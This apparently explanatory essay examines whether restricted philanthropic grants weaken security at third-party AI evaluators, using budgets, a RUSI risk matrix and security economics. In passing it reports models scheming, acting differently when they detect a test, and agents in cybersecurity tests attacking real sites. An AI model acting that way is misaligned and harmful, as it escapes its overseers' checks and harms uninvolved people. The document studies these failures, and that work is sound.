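# Does restricted philanthropic funding weaken security at AI safety organisations?

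## The claim, the organisations and what they hold

Third-party evaluators are organisations that test artificial intelligence models built by others. The company that developed a model gives an evaluator access to it, often before public release. The evaluator then looks for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, for deceptive behaviour and for gaps in the safeguards. Developers use the results when deciding whether a model is fit for release, and governments have begun to include outside testing in their rules. The field is young and small. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, wrote in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations exist to do this work rigorously and securely.

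Most of the secrets an evaluator holds belong to other people. It may have access to an unreleased model, know when the developer plans to launch it, and have notes on how to defeat its safeguards. Operational security means the people, rules and technology an organisation uses to control its secrets, systems and tests.

One explanation for weak security at evaluators and other AI safety nonprofits is that donors pay for research projects but not for running the organisation, which includes security, so nobody pays for security. Writers on charities call the general version of this theory the starvation cycle, in which donors expect low running costs, charities report low costs to please them, and those reports lead donors to expect even lower costs.

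### Four links

As an explanation of security failures, the claim is a chain:

1. Donors restrict their grants to particular projects.
2. Restriction lowers what the recipient spends on overhead, the costs that all its work shares.
3. Lower overhead spending leaves the organisation with weaker security.
4. Weaker security causes the failures that have come to light.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. A donor may restrict a grant and still pay generously towards overhead. An organisation with plenty of overhead money may spend it on a nicer office rather than on security. And a well-guarded organisation can lose a secret through one employee's carelessness, which a bigger budget might not have prevented.

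No published study appears to link the terms of a grant to a security breach, so the evidence has to be pieced together from separate sources. Grant records can show whether donors restrict their money, but not what recipients would have bought with unrestricted funds. Experiments on donors can show how people react to overhead, though usually in charities very different from an AI laboratory's testing partner. Incident reports can explain how an attacker got in, but they seldom show whether a safeguard was missing because the organisation lacked money.

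The explanation is also less likely than it sounds, because all four links must be true. If each link is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the whole chain is about 41 per cent likely (0.8⁴). Even if every link is true, the combined effect may be small, because a modest effect at one step reduces the effect of every later step.

### A grant with no line for the engineer

Suppose a foundation gives a restricted grant to a nonprofit that tests whether AI models can help with cyberattacks. A restricted grant is money that the recipient may spend only on a purpose, or in a period, that the donor has named. This grant pays for one year of one research project.

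| Budget line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Four researchers | $640,000 |
| Computing and model use | $200,000 |
| Outside experts | $60,000 |
| Direct costs | $900,000 |
| Overhead at 10 per cent of direct costs | $90,000 |
| Total | $990,000 |

The 10 per cent is the indirect cost rate, the percentage a funder adds to a project's direct costs to pay for overhead. If the nonprofit runs three projects on identical terms, it has $270,000 a year for shared costs, and finance, legal advice, staff administration and rent use up all of it.

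Now the director wants to hire a security engineer at $200,000. The engineer would protect the accounts, laptops and servers of all three projects, so the salary would be a shared cost. Shared costs would rise to $470,000, and the funders would have to pay a rate of about 17.4 per cent to cover them. The director cannot make the hire if the funders pay only 10 per cent.

General operating support would solve the problem, since the recipient may spend such a grant on anything within its charitable mission. The director could also write a third of the engineer's salary, about $67,000, into each project as a direct cost. If the funders agree, the three restricted grants would together pay for a security engineer. Security is underfunded in this example because of the low rate and a narrow idea of what counts as part of a project, and restriction alone would not cause the shortfall.

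Unrestricted funding doesn't guarantee security either. The same director might spend an unrestricted $200,000 on a fifth researcher and $40,000 of computing. A small increase in the funders' rate may also buy little security. Raising it from 10 to 15 per cent would give the nonprofit another $135,000 a year. If it spent a fifth of that on security, the $27,000 would pay for some outside advice but would be far too little to hire an engineer.

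Developers sometimes help with costs too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers every outside assessor compensation, either as direct payment or as help with the cost of using models, and that some assessors decline. Free use of a model, given by its developer in place of money, is called in-kind credits. Credits could cover the whole computing line in the budget above, but the terms of the grant would determine whether the director could move the saving to a security salary.

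### Who does the evaluating

The best-known evaluators differ in legal form, which matters for the claim because only some of them depend on donors. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, names METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and AVERI, an institute that works on auditing. It also discusses two government institutes.

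METR is a research nonprofit that measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks by themselves. METR's *Privacy Notice* gives its full name as Model Evaluation and Threat Research, Inc., incorporated in Delaware with 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities. Such a charity has no shares to sell to investors, so the money to pay for a security team has to come from gifts, grants or fees.

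Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Until this year it worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that extends its legal status to a project and receives donations for it. In January Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. It said it wanted to grow because it expected demand for its work that a nonprofit would struggle to meet. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer and raised a seed round, an early sale of shares, led by the investment firm 50Y. Philanthropy still funds part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

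Apollo is therefore a public benefit corporation funded by both venture capital and donations. Comparisons between "nonprofits" and "companies" should distinguish an organisation's legal form from its sources of money. Irregular is easier to classify, as a private firm that runs cybersecurity evaluations for developers, including OpenAI.

The government institutes are publicly funded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Hurel and colleagues report that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

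This variety allows a rough test of the claim. If restricted grants are the main cause of weak security, organisations funded by fees, investment or taxes should have security failures less often than charities. The comparison is rough because there are few organisations of any kind, and they differ in size and in the tests they run. An institute that lets a model act on simulated networks faces risks that a charity scoring written answers does not.

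### Weights, access and findings

An evaluator might hold three sorts of thing that a thief would want, and losing them has quite different consequences.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever copies them can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

Pre-release access is permission to use a model before the public can. It often takes the form of a key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. A thief who steals the key can also use the model until somebody notices the theft and cancels the key.

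Sensitive findings include test results, transcripts of the model at work, methods for bypassing safeguards, and anything the developer has shared in confidence about its plans. They are less valuable than model weights but, like weights, cannot be revoked once they leak.

Public sources agree fairly well that evaluators usually have remote access to models and do not hold the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed published evaluation reports and found that outside evaluators can often only send a model questions and read its answers. In a February account of its confidentiality measures, METR (2026) described reaching models through a private network and an internal relay that checks a token on every request. Those are precautions for remote access, and an organisation storing the weights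 itself would need others. METR's August list of data categories (2026) puts model architectures, training processes and release dates in the most sensitive category and does not mention weights.

The access can still go well beyond what a paying customer gets. OpenAI gives some assessors early checkpoints (snapshots of a model before its release), versions with fewer safeguards, and the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. For its first report on risks inside AI companies, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, read their chains of thought and reviewed evidence the companies had not published. The government institutes have similar access. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI, and AISI can switch off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. A stolen key to a model without those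 filters would be more useful to a criminal than an ordinary account.

An evaluator's key to an unreleased model may not be worth stealing for long, because testing can last only about a week. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles the dates from developers' published documents. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and AISI received a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. The transcripts of such tests, however, may stay on the evaluator's servers for much longer.

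A nonprofit evaluator's research notes may also belong, in effect, to the developer. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published, its confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the evaluator's own work based on them. The evaluator must take "all actions reasonably necessary" to protect this material and needs written approval before publishing. The nonprofit must therefore pay to protect its notes, using the developer's fee if it accepts one and donors' money if it does not.

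Outsiders do sometimes hold weights. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues cite the episode as an accidental exposure. Still, a poorly funded evaluator is unlikely to be where a frontier model's weights are stolen, which is the disaster people tend to picture. It could cause smaller losses, either a period of illicit use of a powerful model or a leak of findings and plans.

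That could change, because evaluators are asking for more access. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with AVERI, argues that questions and answers alone can no longer reveal how they behave. In one experiment it presents as evidence, researchers removed the passages in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about being in a test, and the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary access does not allow. By September Apollo Research was calling for evaluators to be embedded at developers with the same access as employees.

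### RUSI's access levels and risk categories

Hurel and colleagues took their three levels of access from Charnock and colleagues, who devised them to make the word "appropriate" in the European Union's code of practice more specific.

At AL1 (black-box access), the evaluator can question the model and see its outputs, but gets only basic documentation. At AL2 (grey-box access), the evaluator can also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word, and can train it further on chosen data. The developer provides fuller documentation on training and safeguards. At AL3 (white-box access), the evaluator gets complete access to the model's internals and comprehensive documentation.

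The two groups describe AL3 slightly differently, and the difference affects the risk of theft. Hurel and colleagues include full access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe full access to activations and gradients (the internal signals of a model as it runs and learns), and note that an evaluator can work with these through a remote interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Remote access would still carry some risk, because enough internal signals can help an attacker work out parts of the model.

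The RUSI report sorts the dangers into seven categories and rates how much each type of access contributes to each danger. Three of its eight types of access matter most here: asking the model questions, having evaluation data and results, and reading the model's internals.

| Risk category | What happens | Questions to the model | Evaluation results | Reading internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An adversary gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers | Medium | No rating | High |
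| Capability reconstruction | An adversary learns enough about the training process to build something similar | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model manipulation | An adversary alters the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden trigger | No rating | Low | No rating |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | An adversary gets the model to ignore its safeguards | High | Medium | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Somebody reveals sensitive material by mistake | Low | High | High |
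| Credential compromise | An adversary obtains an evaluator's passwords or keys | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the agreed period and an adversary uses it | Medium | No rating | No rating |

Weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, has its own column in the matrix, but Hurel and colleagues treat it as a possible result of the other seven. They consider the ability to alter a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access.

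An evaluator with remote access and a store of results has two high ratings, one for jailbreaks and one for the accidental exposure of results. Finding jailbreaks is a large part of what developers want from evaluators. Competent housekeeping, such as checking who can open which folder and what a public website can reach, prevents accidental exposure. The invented budget above didn't cover this work, so the funding explanation is at least relevant to this risk.

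The ratings do not support a much stronger conclusion than that. They came from three online workshops between October and December 2025 and from consultations with individual specialists. The 39 experts involved came from developers, evaluators, government and civil society, and reviewers commented on drafts early in 2026. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and admit that some of the threats are hypothetical. A "high" rating means that the access in question is a main route for the attack, not that the attack is likely, and the matrix contains no frequencies. Many of the report's real-world examples come from settings other than third-party evaluation.

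Google supported the project and, as a developer, has a direct interest in how much access outsiders receive. The report includes the usual statement that its views are not necessarily Google's, and evaluators also took part in the workshops, so there is no particular reason to think the ratings favour one side. But the report presents concerns negotiated among people with a stake in the issue. It leaves out open models and access by government regulators. It also does not cover evaluators' budgets, so it cannot show whether donors' restrictions make any of the risks worse.

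### Intrusions and containment failures

Hurel and colleagues focus on deliberate attackers and honest mistakes, and largely set aside problems that a model causes on its own. Several of the best-known incidents of 2026 were of this third kind, so it is useful to have a separate term for it.

An intrusion is an outsider gaining, or trying to gain, access to an organisation's systems or data. A containment failure is a model under test acting on real systems outside the test. METR draws the same line in disclosing its two security incidents of 2026, both of them the work of outside attackers, and deals separately with the question of whether AI agents had hacked anyone during its evaluations. (An initial scan had found no evidence of it.)

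A containment failure can happen without a model escaping its sandbox, the sealed-off environment that separates a test from the rest of an organisation's systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test in July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it stresses that none escaped the sandbox. In a test at Irregular, the internet connection was a mistake. OpenAI (2026) reports that the test should have been offline. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real web domain, and the model attacked the real site.

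An intruder at an evaluator mostly threatens the evaluator and the developers who trusted it, whereas a model outside anyone's control can also harm people with no connection to either.

The connection to funding differs too. A test environment is part of a research project, so a donor who funds the project can pay for containment and monitoring as direct costs, even under a tightly restricted grant. Logins, laptops and servers serve the whole organisation, and such a grant tends not to cover them. The funding explanation therefore fits intrusions better than containment failures. But containment can also depend on shared services. AISI had no monitoring built to watch that evaluation as it ran, and the institute's general security team, the sort of service a charity would book as overhead, noticed the strange traffic.

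## What economic theory says about who underinvests in security

An organisation underinvests in security when spending one more dollar would prevent more than a dollar of expected loss. (Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.) Once another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss, further spending costs more than it saves. An organisation that spends the right amount can still be breached, so a breach doesn't prove underinvestment.

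The definition doesn't specify whose losses count. If a thief copies an evaluator's notes on defeating a model's safeguards, the evaluator pays for the clean-up and may lose a client. The developer loses its secrets, and other people may be harmed if someone uses the notes in an attack. These are external losses, meaning harm from a security failure that falls on anyone other than the organisation that failed. An evaluator can therefore spend the ideal amount for itself but far too little to protect everyone else, and more generous grants would not necessarily change that.

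### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much an organisation should spend to protect a given set of information. Write L for the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attempts one, and v for the probability that an attempt succeeds if the organisation adds no security. The organisation then spends z dollars, which lowers the probability of success to S(z). One of the two formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied is

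S(z) = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β describe how productive security spending is. With β = 1 and α = 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, and the next $100,000 only brings it down to a third of where it began. No finite sum brings it to zero.

The organisation wants to minimise the sum of what it spends and what it expects to lose, z + S(z)L. That sum reaches its lowest point when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

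αβvL / (αz + 1)^(β+1) = 1

Solving for z gives the optimum:

z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

If αβvL is 1 or less, the organisation does best to spend nothing.

Gordon and Loeb also proved that, for both of their formulas, optimal spending z* is always below 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of vL, the loss an organisation would expect without any new security. For the formula above with β = 1, the maximum is 25 per cent.

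The 37 per cent limit depends on the model's assumptions. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for other formulas. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that it holds whenever S is log-convex in spending, which means roughly that each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. That roughly describes an organisation that can choose among independent protections and buys the best value first. But Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed cases that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's general conditions and have an optimum close to 50 per cent. When Willemson relaxed one technical condition about smoothness, the optimum could approach 100 per cent. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who weighs costs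 and benefits, and finds that the Gordon–Loeb optimum is too low over a broad range of vulnerabilities.

Gordon and Loeb make two other assumptions that matter for a small nonprofit. They suppose that the organisation already has some security and can add to it gradually, for example by having its IT staff spend more hours on it. A charity with no IT staff may have to pay a large fixed cost before it gets any security, and if that cost is high enough, its best choice is to buy none. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets. Their formula was therefore not meant for a stolen model that helps somebody start a pandemic, though it can help with a leak that costs other people tens of millions of dollars.

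### A worked case with an external loss

In this example, an evaluator has v = 0.3, α = 0.00001 per dollar and β = 1, and somebody is certain to attempt an attack. A breach would cost the evaluator $1m and everyone else $50m. All the numbers are illustrative, including α, which has the same value in Gordon and Loeb's own examples.

If the evaluator counts only its own loss, αvL is 3 and the optimum is (√3 − 1)/0.00001, or about $73,000. If L is instead the whole $51m loss to society, the optimum is about $1.14m, more than fifteen times as much.

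Gordon and Loeb published this extension with two co-authors in 2015, showing that counting external losses should raise an organisation's security spending by at most 37 per cent of the expected external loss, under similar conditions to before. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar substitution in a model of firms that deploy AI, where someone planning for society acts as if the firm's loss were larger by the external share. The planner sometimes prefers no deployment where the firm would have gone ahead. The equivalent for an evaluator would be to turn down access that it cannot protect.

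Few organisations are wholly selfish or wholly selfless, so the table below also includes an evaluator that counts a tenth of the external loss and therefore acts as if a breach would cost $6m.

| Spending on security | Who would choose it | Chance of a breach | Expected loss to the evaluator | Expected loss to everyone, evaluator included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Nobody in this example | 30% | $300,000 | $15.3m |
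| $50,000 | An evaluator under a tight grant rule | 20% | $200,000 | $10.2m |
| $73,000 | One that counts only its own loss | 17.3% | $173,000 | $8.8m |
| $324,000 | One that counts a tenth of the external loss | 7.1% | $71,000 | $3.6m |
| $1.14m | One that counts all of it | 2.4% | $24,000 | $1.2m |

Now suppose the evaluator's grant terms prevent it from spending more than $50,000 on security. If the rule were lifted, a self-interested evaluator would raise its spending only to $73,000. The extra $23,000 would still be worthwhile, because it would prevent about $1.4m of expected loss to everyone, but that is only about 15 per cent of what raising spending to the social optimum would prevent. The evaluator also has little reason to argue with its donors about the rule, because lifting it would reduce the sum of its security spending and its own expected loss only from $250,000 to about $246,000.

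An evaluator that counts a tenth of the external loss responds very differently when the donor lifts the same rule. It raises its security spending from $50,000 to $324,000, which cuts its chance of a breach from 20 to 7 per cent and closes almost three quarters of the gap. The effect of a donor's restriction therefore depends heavily on how much the recipient cares about other people's losses.

The result survives some changes to the inputs better than others.

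| Change to the example | Counts only its own loss | Counts a tenth of the external loss | Counts all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $73,000 | $324,000 | $1.14m |
| v = 0.1 | $0 | $145,000 | $614,000 |
| v = 0.6 | $145,000 | $500,000 | $1.65m |
| Spending ten times as productive (α = 0.0001) | $45,000 | $124,000 | $381,000 |
| Spending a tenth as productive (α = 0.000001) | $0 | $342,000 | $2.91m |
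| β = 2 | $82,000 | $230,000 | $574,000 |
| External loss of $5m | $73,000 | $112,000 | $324,000 |

In three of these seven cases, the $50,000 rule makes no difference to the self-interested evaluator, which would have spent less anyway. In all seven, the rule restricts the spending of the evaluator that counts a tenth of the external loss. The size of the external loss matters a great deal, and it is the number people know least about.

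Fixed costs worsen underinvestment when an organisation counts only its own losses. The nonprofit in the earlier budget wanted to hire a security engineer for $200,000. In the worked case, spending that sum would cut the evaluator's chance of a breach from 30 to 10 per cent and its own expected loss by $200,000. The evaluator would therefore be indifferent between hiring and doing nothing, even though the hire would save everyone together $10.2m.

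None of this settles who should pay. The $1.14m is about 38 per cent of that nonprofit's income of $2.97m, and a charity could reasonably say that the people it would protect from losses should contribute.

### When the guard is not the victim

In *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review of the field, Anderson and Moore argue that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. They write that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them doesn't suffer from the failure. For example, American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a card transaction, unless the bank could show that the customer was cheating. British banks generally got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson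 and Moore attribute this to moral hazard, arguing that staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

The case of the British banks fits poorly with the funding explanation and with the Gordon–Loeb model, in which more security spending always means fewer breaches. If carelessness can outweigh a larger budget, comparing organisations' security spending may show little about how secure they are.

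Anderson and Moore also describe how a group's security can depend on its least careful member, as a besieged city's safety depends on the family that guards its section of wall worst. A developer that gives the same secret to several evaluators has this problem. If five evaluators each spend the self-interested $73,000 and their breaches are independent, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one will be breached. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a related result for financial institutions in a network where one compromise can lead to another. The gap between what an institution spends on security and what it should spend grows with its reach to others through the network. An evaluator with access to four developers' internal models, as METR had, might have a long reach for a small organisation if an intruder could get from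 its systems into the developers' systems.

The law could in principle make an evaluator pay for the harm it causes, turning external loss into private loss, but only up to the value of the evaluator's assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, and so may take too little care. A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive to take care, because anyone who takes proper care escapes liability. OpenAI's contractual demand for all reasonably necessary precautions resembles such a rule. Even so, if all of the harm in the worked case fell on others and proper care meant the socially optimal level, a self-interested evaluator with less than about $12.5m to lose would save money by being negligent. Insurance may not help much, because Shavell also found that people with few assets have less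 reason to buy it, since part of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay.

Organisations don't always underinvest in security when a breach would also harm others. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) shows that when an attacker can choose among several targets, each organisation may spend too much on its own defences, because part of the benefit is diverting attacks to others. It also argues, by analogy rather than from a formal result, that the same organisations will spend too little on sharing warning signs. An attacker who wants an unreleased model, and knows that three evaluators have access to it, might switch targets in this way. This possibility weakens any general claim that evaluators must underinvest. It matters less if the attacker wants one evaluator's own test results, since the other evaluators don't have them.

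### Would a safety nonprofit care more?

People who run AI safety nonprofits might well object to this argument. They founded their organisations to prevent public harm, so they presumably consider it when they decide how much to spend on security. They also depend on developers' trust, and an evaluator that leaks a developer's secrets may never get access to another unreleased model.

Some economic theory suggests that nonprofits skimp less on security than companies do. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, consider a founder who can save money by lowering quality in a way that the customer cannot prove in court. Security often fits this description, since a developer cannot easily check what an evaluator does with its files. A company's founder can keep the savings as cash, but a nonprofit's founder can take them only as perks, such as better offices or shorter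 hours, which Glaeser and Shleifer assume are worth less than cash. The nonprofit's founder therefore has less incentive to skimp, so quality is higher even if the founder is entirely selfish.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, unrestricted donations raise quality further, because a nonprofit that already has pleasant offices gains little from skimping on quality to make them more pleasant. This gives donors a reason, unrelated to overhead rates, to prefer general support. But Glaeser and Shleifer also note that money inside a nonprofit is often fungible, so managers can use even a targeted gift for general purposes. For example, a grant for a researcher the organisation was already paying from its own funds frees those funds for something else. Restrictions would then matter less than they appear to, at least for an organisation that has some general funds to free up.

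This is harder to apply to an evaluator because money not spent on security usually goes to research, which the staff may value more than cash. Caring about the public doesn't remove the temptation to underspend on security, because the research is also supposed to help the public. Suppose a director counts every dollar of external loss but believes a dollar of research does $10 worth of good. The director will stop adding to security when the next dollar would prevent less than $10 of loss, which in the worked case happens at about $291,000 instead of $1.14m. A director who believes research does $51 of good per dollar will spend $73,000, the same as a director who ignores external losses.

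An evaluator's fear of losing access is a more solid reason to expect good security, because it doesn't depend on altruism. If a breach would cost the evaluator a further $4m in lost work, its private loss rises from $1m to $5m and its preferred spending on security rises from $73,000 to about $287,000. But the evaluator loses that work only if the developer learns of the breach. If the developer would hear of only half of all breaches, preferred spending falls to $200,000. Developers can raise it again by checking, though evaluators have some reason to resist checks that take up their time.

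Donors can still be to blame despite this argument. The more an evaluator cares about harm to others, or fears losing its access, the more it wants to spend on security and the more a tight grant constrains it. Funding limits are therefore a better explanation for weak security at conscientious organisations than at others.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

A third possibility is that an organisation has the money and the motive but lacks the skill or attention. *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (Moore, Dynes and Chang, 2015) reports interviews with people who manage security at companies. Moore told My TechDecisions that some senior managers wanted to fund security faster than their security chiefs could hire for it, while others held back money because they doubted that staff could be found to use it. The interviews describe companies in 2015 and, as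 the researchers acknowledged, do not generalise to the whole profession, but they show that a shortage of staff can limit security even when money is available.

Boards can contribute to the problem. Most participants interviewed for *Inexpert Supervision*, a study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, said that directors without expertise often ask superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?", or react to whatever has been in the news. Some of these boards relied on the security chief they were supervising to teach them how to do it. A small nonprofit's board may not have a security chief to learn from.

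Budget limits, external loss and lack of skill can all produce the same badly protected server. They differ in what else should be true.

| Evidence | If a tight budget is the cause | If external loss is the cause | If lack of skill or attention is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A donor lifts the restrictions on an existing grant | Security spending rises soon afterwards | Most of the freed money goes to research | Spending may rise, with little improvement |
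| A developer makes breaches more costly to the evaluator and gives it no extra money | Little changes where grant terms prevent the evaluator from moving money | Security spending rises at the expense of research | The evaluator worries more but may buy the wrong things |
| The safeguards an organisation lacks | Expensive ones, such as staff to watch for intruders | Those that mainly protect developers and the public | Cheap and basic ones, such as closing old accounts |
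| Evaluators funded by fees or investors | They have better security than charities | They do no better if they have as little to lose | They do better only if they have more expertise |
| Weak security at an organisation with unrestricted money to spare | This should be rare | This can persist | This can persist |

The type of safeguard is probably the easiest of these to check from outside, because incident reports sometimes mention what was missing. If an intruder got in through an account that somebody forgot to close, a shortage of money is a poor explanation, since closing the account costs almost nothing. A tight budget could still be the indirect cause if the organisation couldn't afford an IT administrator and left the job to an overworked office manager, who forgot the account.

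Changes in funding would be better evidence, but they need careful interpretation. Free advice from a security firm helps both organisations that lack skill and those that lack the money to pay for it, so an improvement wouldn't show which was missing. A large unrestricted grant often arrives when an organisation is growing and would be hiring security staff anyway. The most useful comparison would hold total funding constant and change only the restrictions on it. Failing that, one could look at what organisations did before the money came. By its own reckoning, the evaluator that counts a tenth of the external loss is about $500,000 worse off under the $50,000 rule, so it should be asking donors for exceptions, charging developers for security or writing an engineer's salary into project budgets. An evaluator that has tried none of these either doesn't mind the rule very much or hasn't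 noticed how much it loses.

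## Experiments on donors and accounting studies of overhead

### From a survey to a theory

The theory of the starvation cycle grew out of the Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project, a study of American charities by the Urban Institute's National Center for Charitable Statistics and Indiana University's Center on Philanthropy. The researchers, who reported in 2004, examined more than 220,000 Form 990s, the charities' annual tax returns, and carried out 1,500 in-depth surveys. More than a third of the charities reported no fundraising costs, and one in eight reported no management or general expenses. The researchers also found computers that didn't work, staff without the training their jobs required and, in one case, furniture so worn out that movers refused to move it.

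Five years later, Gregory and Howard (2009), in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, drew on these findings to describe a loop. Both worked at the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits. Their loop runs like this:

1. Funders expect charities to run on less overhead than they need.
2. Charities feel pressure to conform, since one that reported its true costs while the others kept quiet could lose a major funder.
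3. Charities spend too little on overhead, and they also report less than they spend.
4. Funders see the low figures, take them as normal and expect as little or less the next time.

The third step combines two responses that both lead a charity to report low overhead. It can stop replacing its old servers, which weakens it, or replace them and book the cost as part of a programme, which does not. Gregory and Howard looked closely at four American youth charities that reported overhead of 13 to 22 per cent of their spending. The true figures were 17 to 35 per cent, so the low reported overhead was partly due to under-reporting.

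Gregory and Howard describe the first step of the cycle as funders' unrealistic expectations, but they also write that most funders know their rates are too low. In a survey of 820 grantmaking foundations, only 20 per cent said that their grants included enough overhead to cover the time grantees spent on reporting. A foundation that knows its rates are too low has not been misled by tax returns, and may be hoping that another funder will pay. In that case, more honest accounts would do little to break the cycle.

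In the 2004 project's survey, too, more respondents felt pressure from government agencies (36 per cent) and donors (30 per cent) than from foundations (24 per cent), the kind of funder that matters most to AI safety nonprofits.

Underspending may continue after its cause is removed. The chief executive of one of the four youth charities had long known that it needed a chief operating officer, but the charity could not afford one. When the board created the post, the staff objected because they had worked without one for so long that the idea shocked them. A research organisation that had similarly got used to having no security engineer might not hire one for some time after the restrictions on its grants were lifted.

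### A shortfall on one grant

Gregory and Howard reported that foundations typically allowed 10 to 15 per cent of each grant for indirect costs. None of the government contracts at the four youth charities allowed more than 15 per cent. Real overhead was 17 to 35 per cent, so in most cases the allowance did not cover it.

These percentages are shares of the whole grant or of total spending, so they are lower than the equivalent indirect cost rates. A rate of 10 per cent is equivalent to an overhead ratio (overhead divided by total spending) of 9.1 per cent. A charity with an overhead ratio of 35 per cent would need a rate of about 54 per cent to recover its costs.

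One of Bridgespan's clients added up the hours its staff spent on the reporting requirements of a single government grant and found that administering the grant took about 31 per cent of its value. The funder had allowed 13 per cent. If the grant had been worth $500,000, the sums would have been these:

| | Share of the grant | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of administering the grant | 31% | $155,000 |
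| Indirect costs the funder allowed | 13% | $65,000 |
| Shortfall | 18% | $90,000 |

The charity would have had to find $90,000 elsewhere before it paid for any of its shared IT, rent or security. A second grant on the same terms would have doubled the shortfall to $180,000. Each such grant leaves a charity with less unrestricted money, so security could plausibly slip when the charity is growing fast.

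But this was one grant at one client. Bridgespan advises nonprofits, and Gregory and Howard's article asks funders to pay more, so they had some reason to choose a vivid case. *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Lecy and Searing, 2014) cites less dramatic evidence that supports the same conclusion. In a national study, 44 per cent of nonprofits with government contracts said that the payments did not cover the full cost of their services. Some large funders have since become more generous. *How nonprofits can become more resilient* (Ohio State News) reports that the Ford Foundation and others now put 20 to 25 per cent of their grants towards overhead, or give unrestricted funding.

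### Who minds paying for overhead?

The theory assumes that donors punish overhead, and there is good evidence that members of the public do. IZA World of Labor's *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?* describes data from a website where schoolteachers ask for money for classroom projects. The website adds its own costs, which are unrelated to the quality of the project. Donors were still less likely to give when those costs were high relative to the sum requested.

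In 2014 Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy published an experiment in *Science* that tested whether donors dislike overhead itself or only dislike paying for it themselves. An education foundation wrote to 40,000 Americans who had given to similar causes in the previous five years about a new programme that would cost $20,000. The researchers randomly divided the recipients into four groups of 10,000, and the foundation told three of the groups that a private donor had already given $10,000. Uri Gneezy describes the design in Behavioral Scientist's *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*, and KPBS's *San Diego Study Shows How To Double Charitable Giving* gives the sums for two groups.

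| Group | What the foundation told them about the first $10,000 | Raised from 10,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | Less than in any other group |
| Seed money | It had already gone towards the programme | About $13,200 |
| Matching | It would match each new dollar, up to $10,000 | $12,210 |
| Overhead-free | It would pay all the overhead | $23,120 |

The seed-money figure follows from the percentages in the *Science* abstract, which *Researchers find a way of avoiding overhead aversion in charity donations* (2014) reprints. The overhead-free offer raised 75 per cent more than seed money and 89 per cent more than matching. The share of people who donated was 80 per cent higher than with seed money and 94 per cent higher than with matching. The offer therefore raised more by bringing in more donors, and the average gift must have been about 3 per cent smaller, since the number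 of donors grew slightly more than the total.

A laboratory experiment in the same paper had a similar result. Donations fell as overhead rose, but only when donors had to pay for the overhead themselves.

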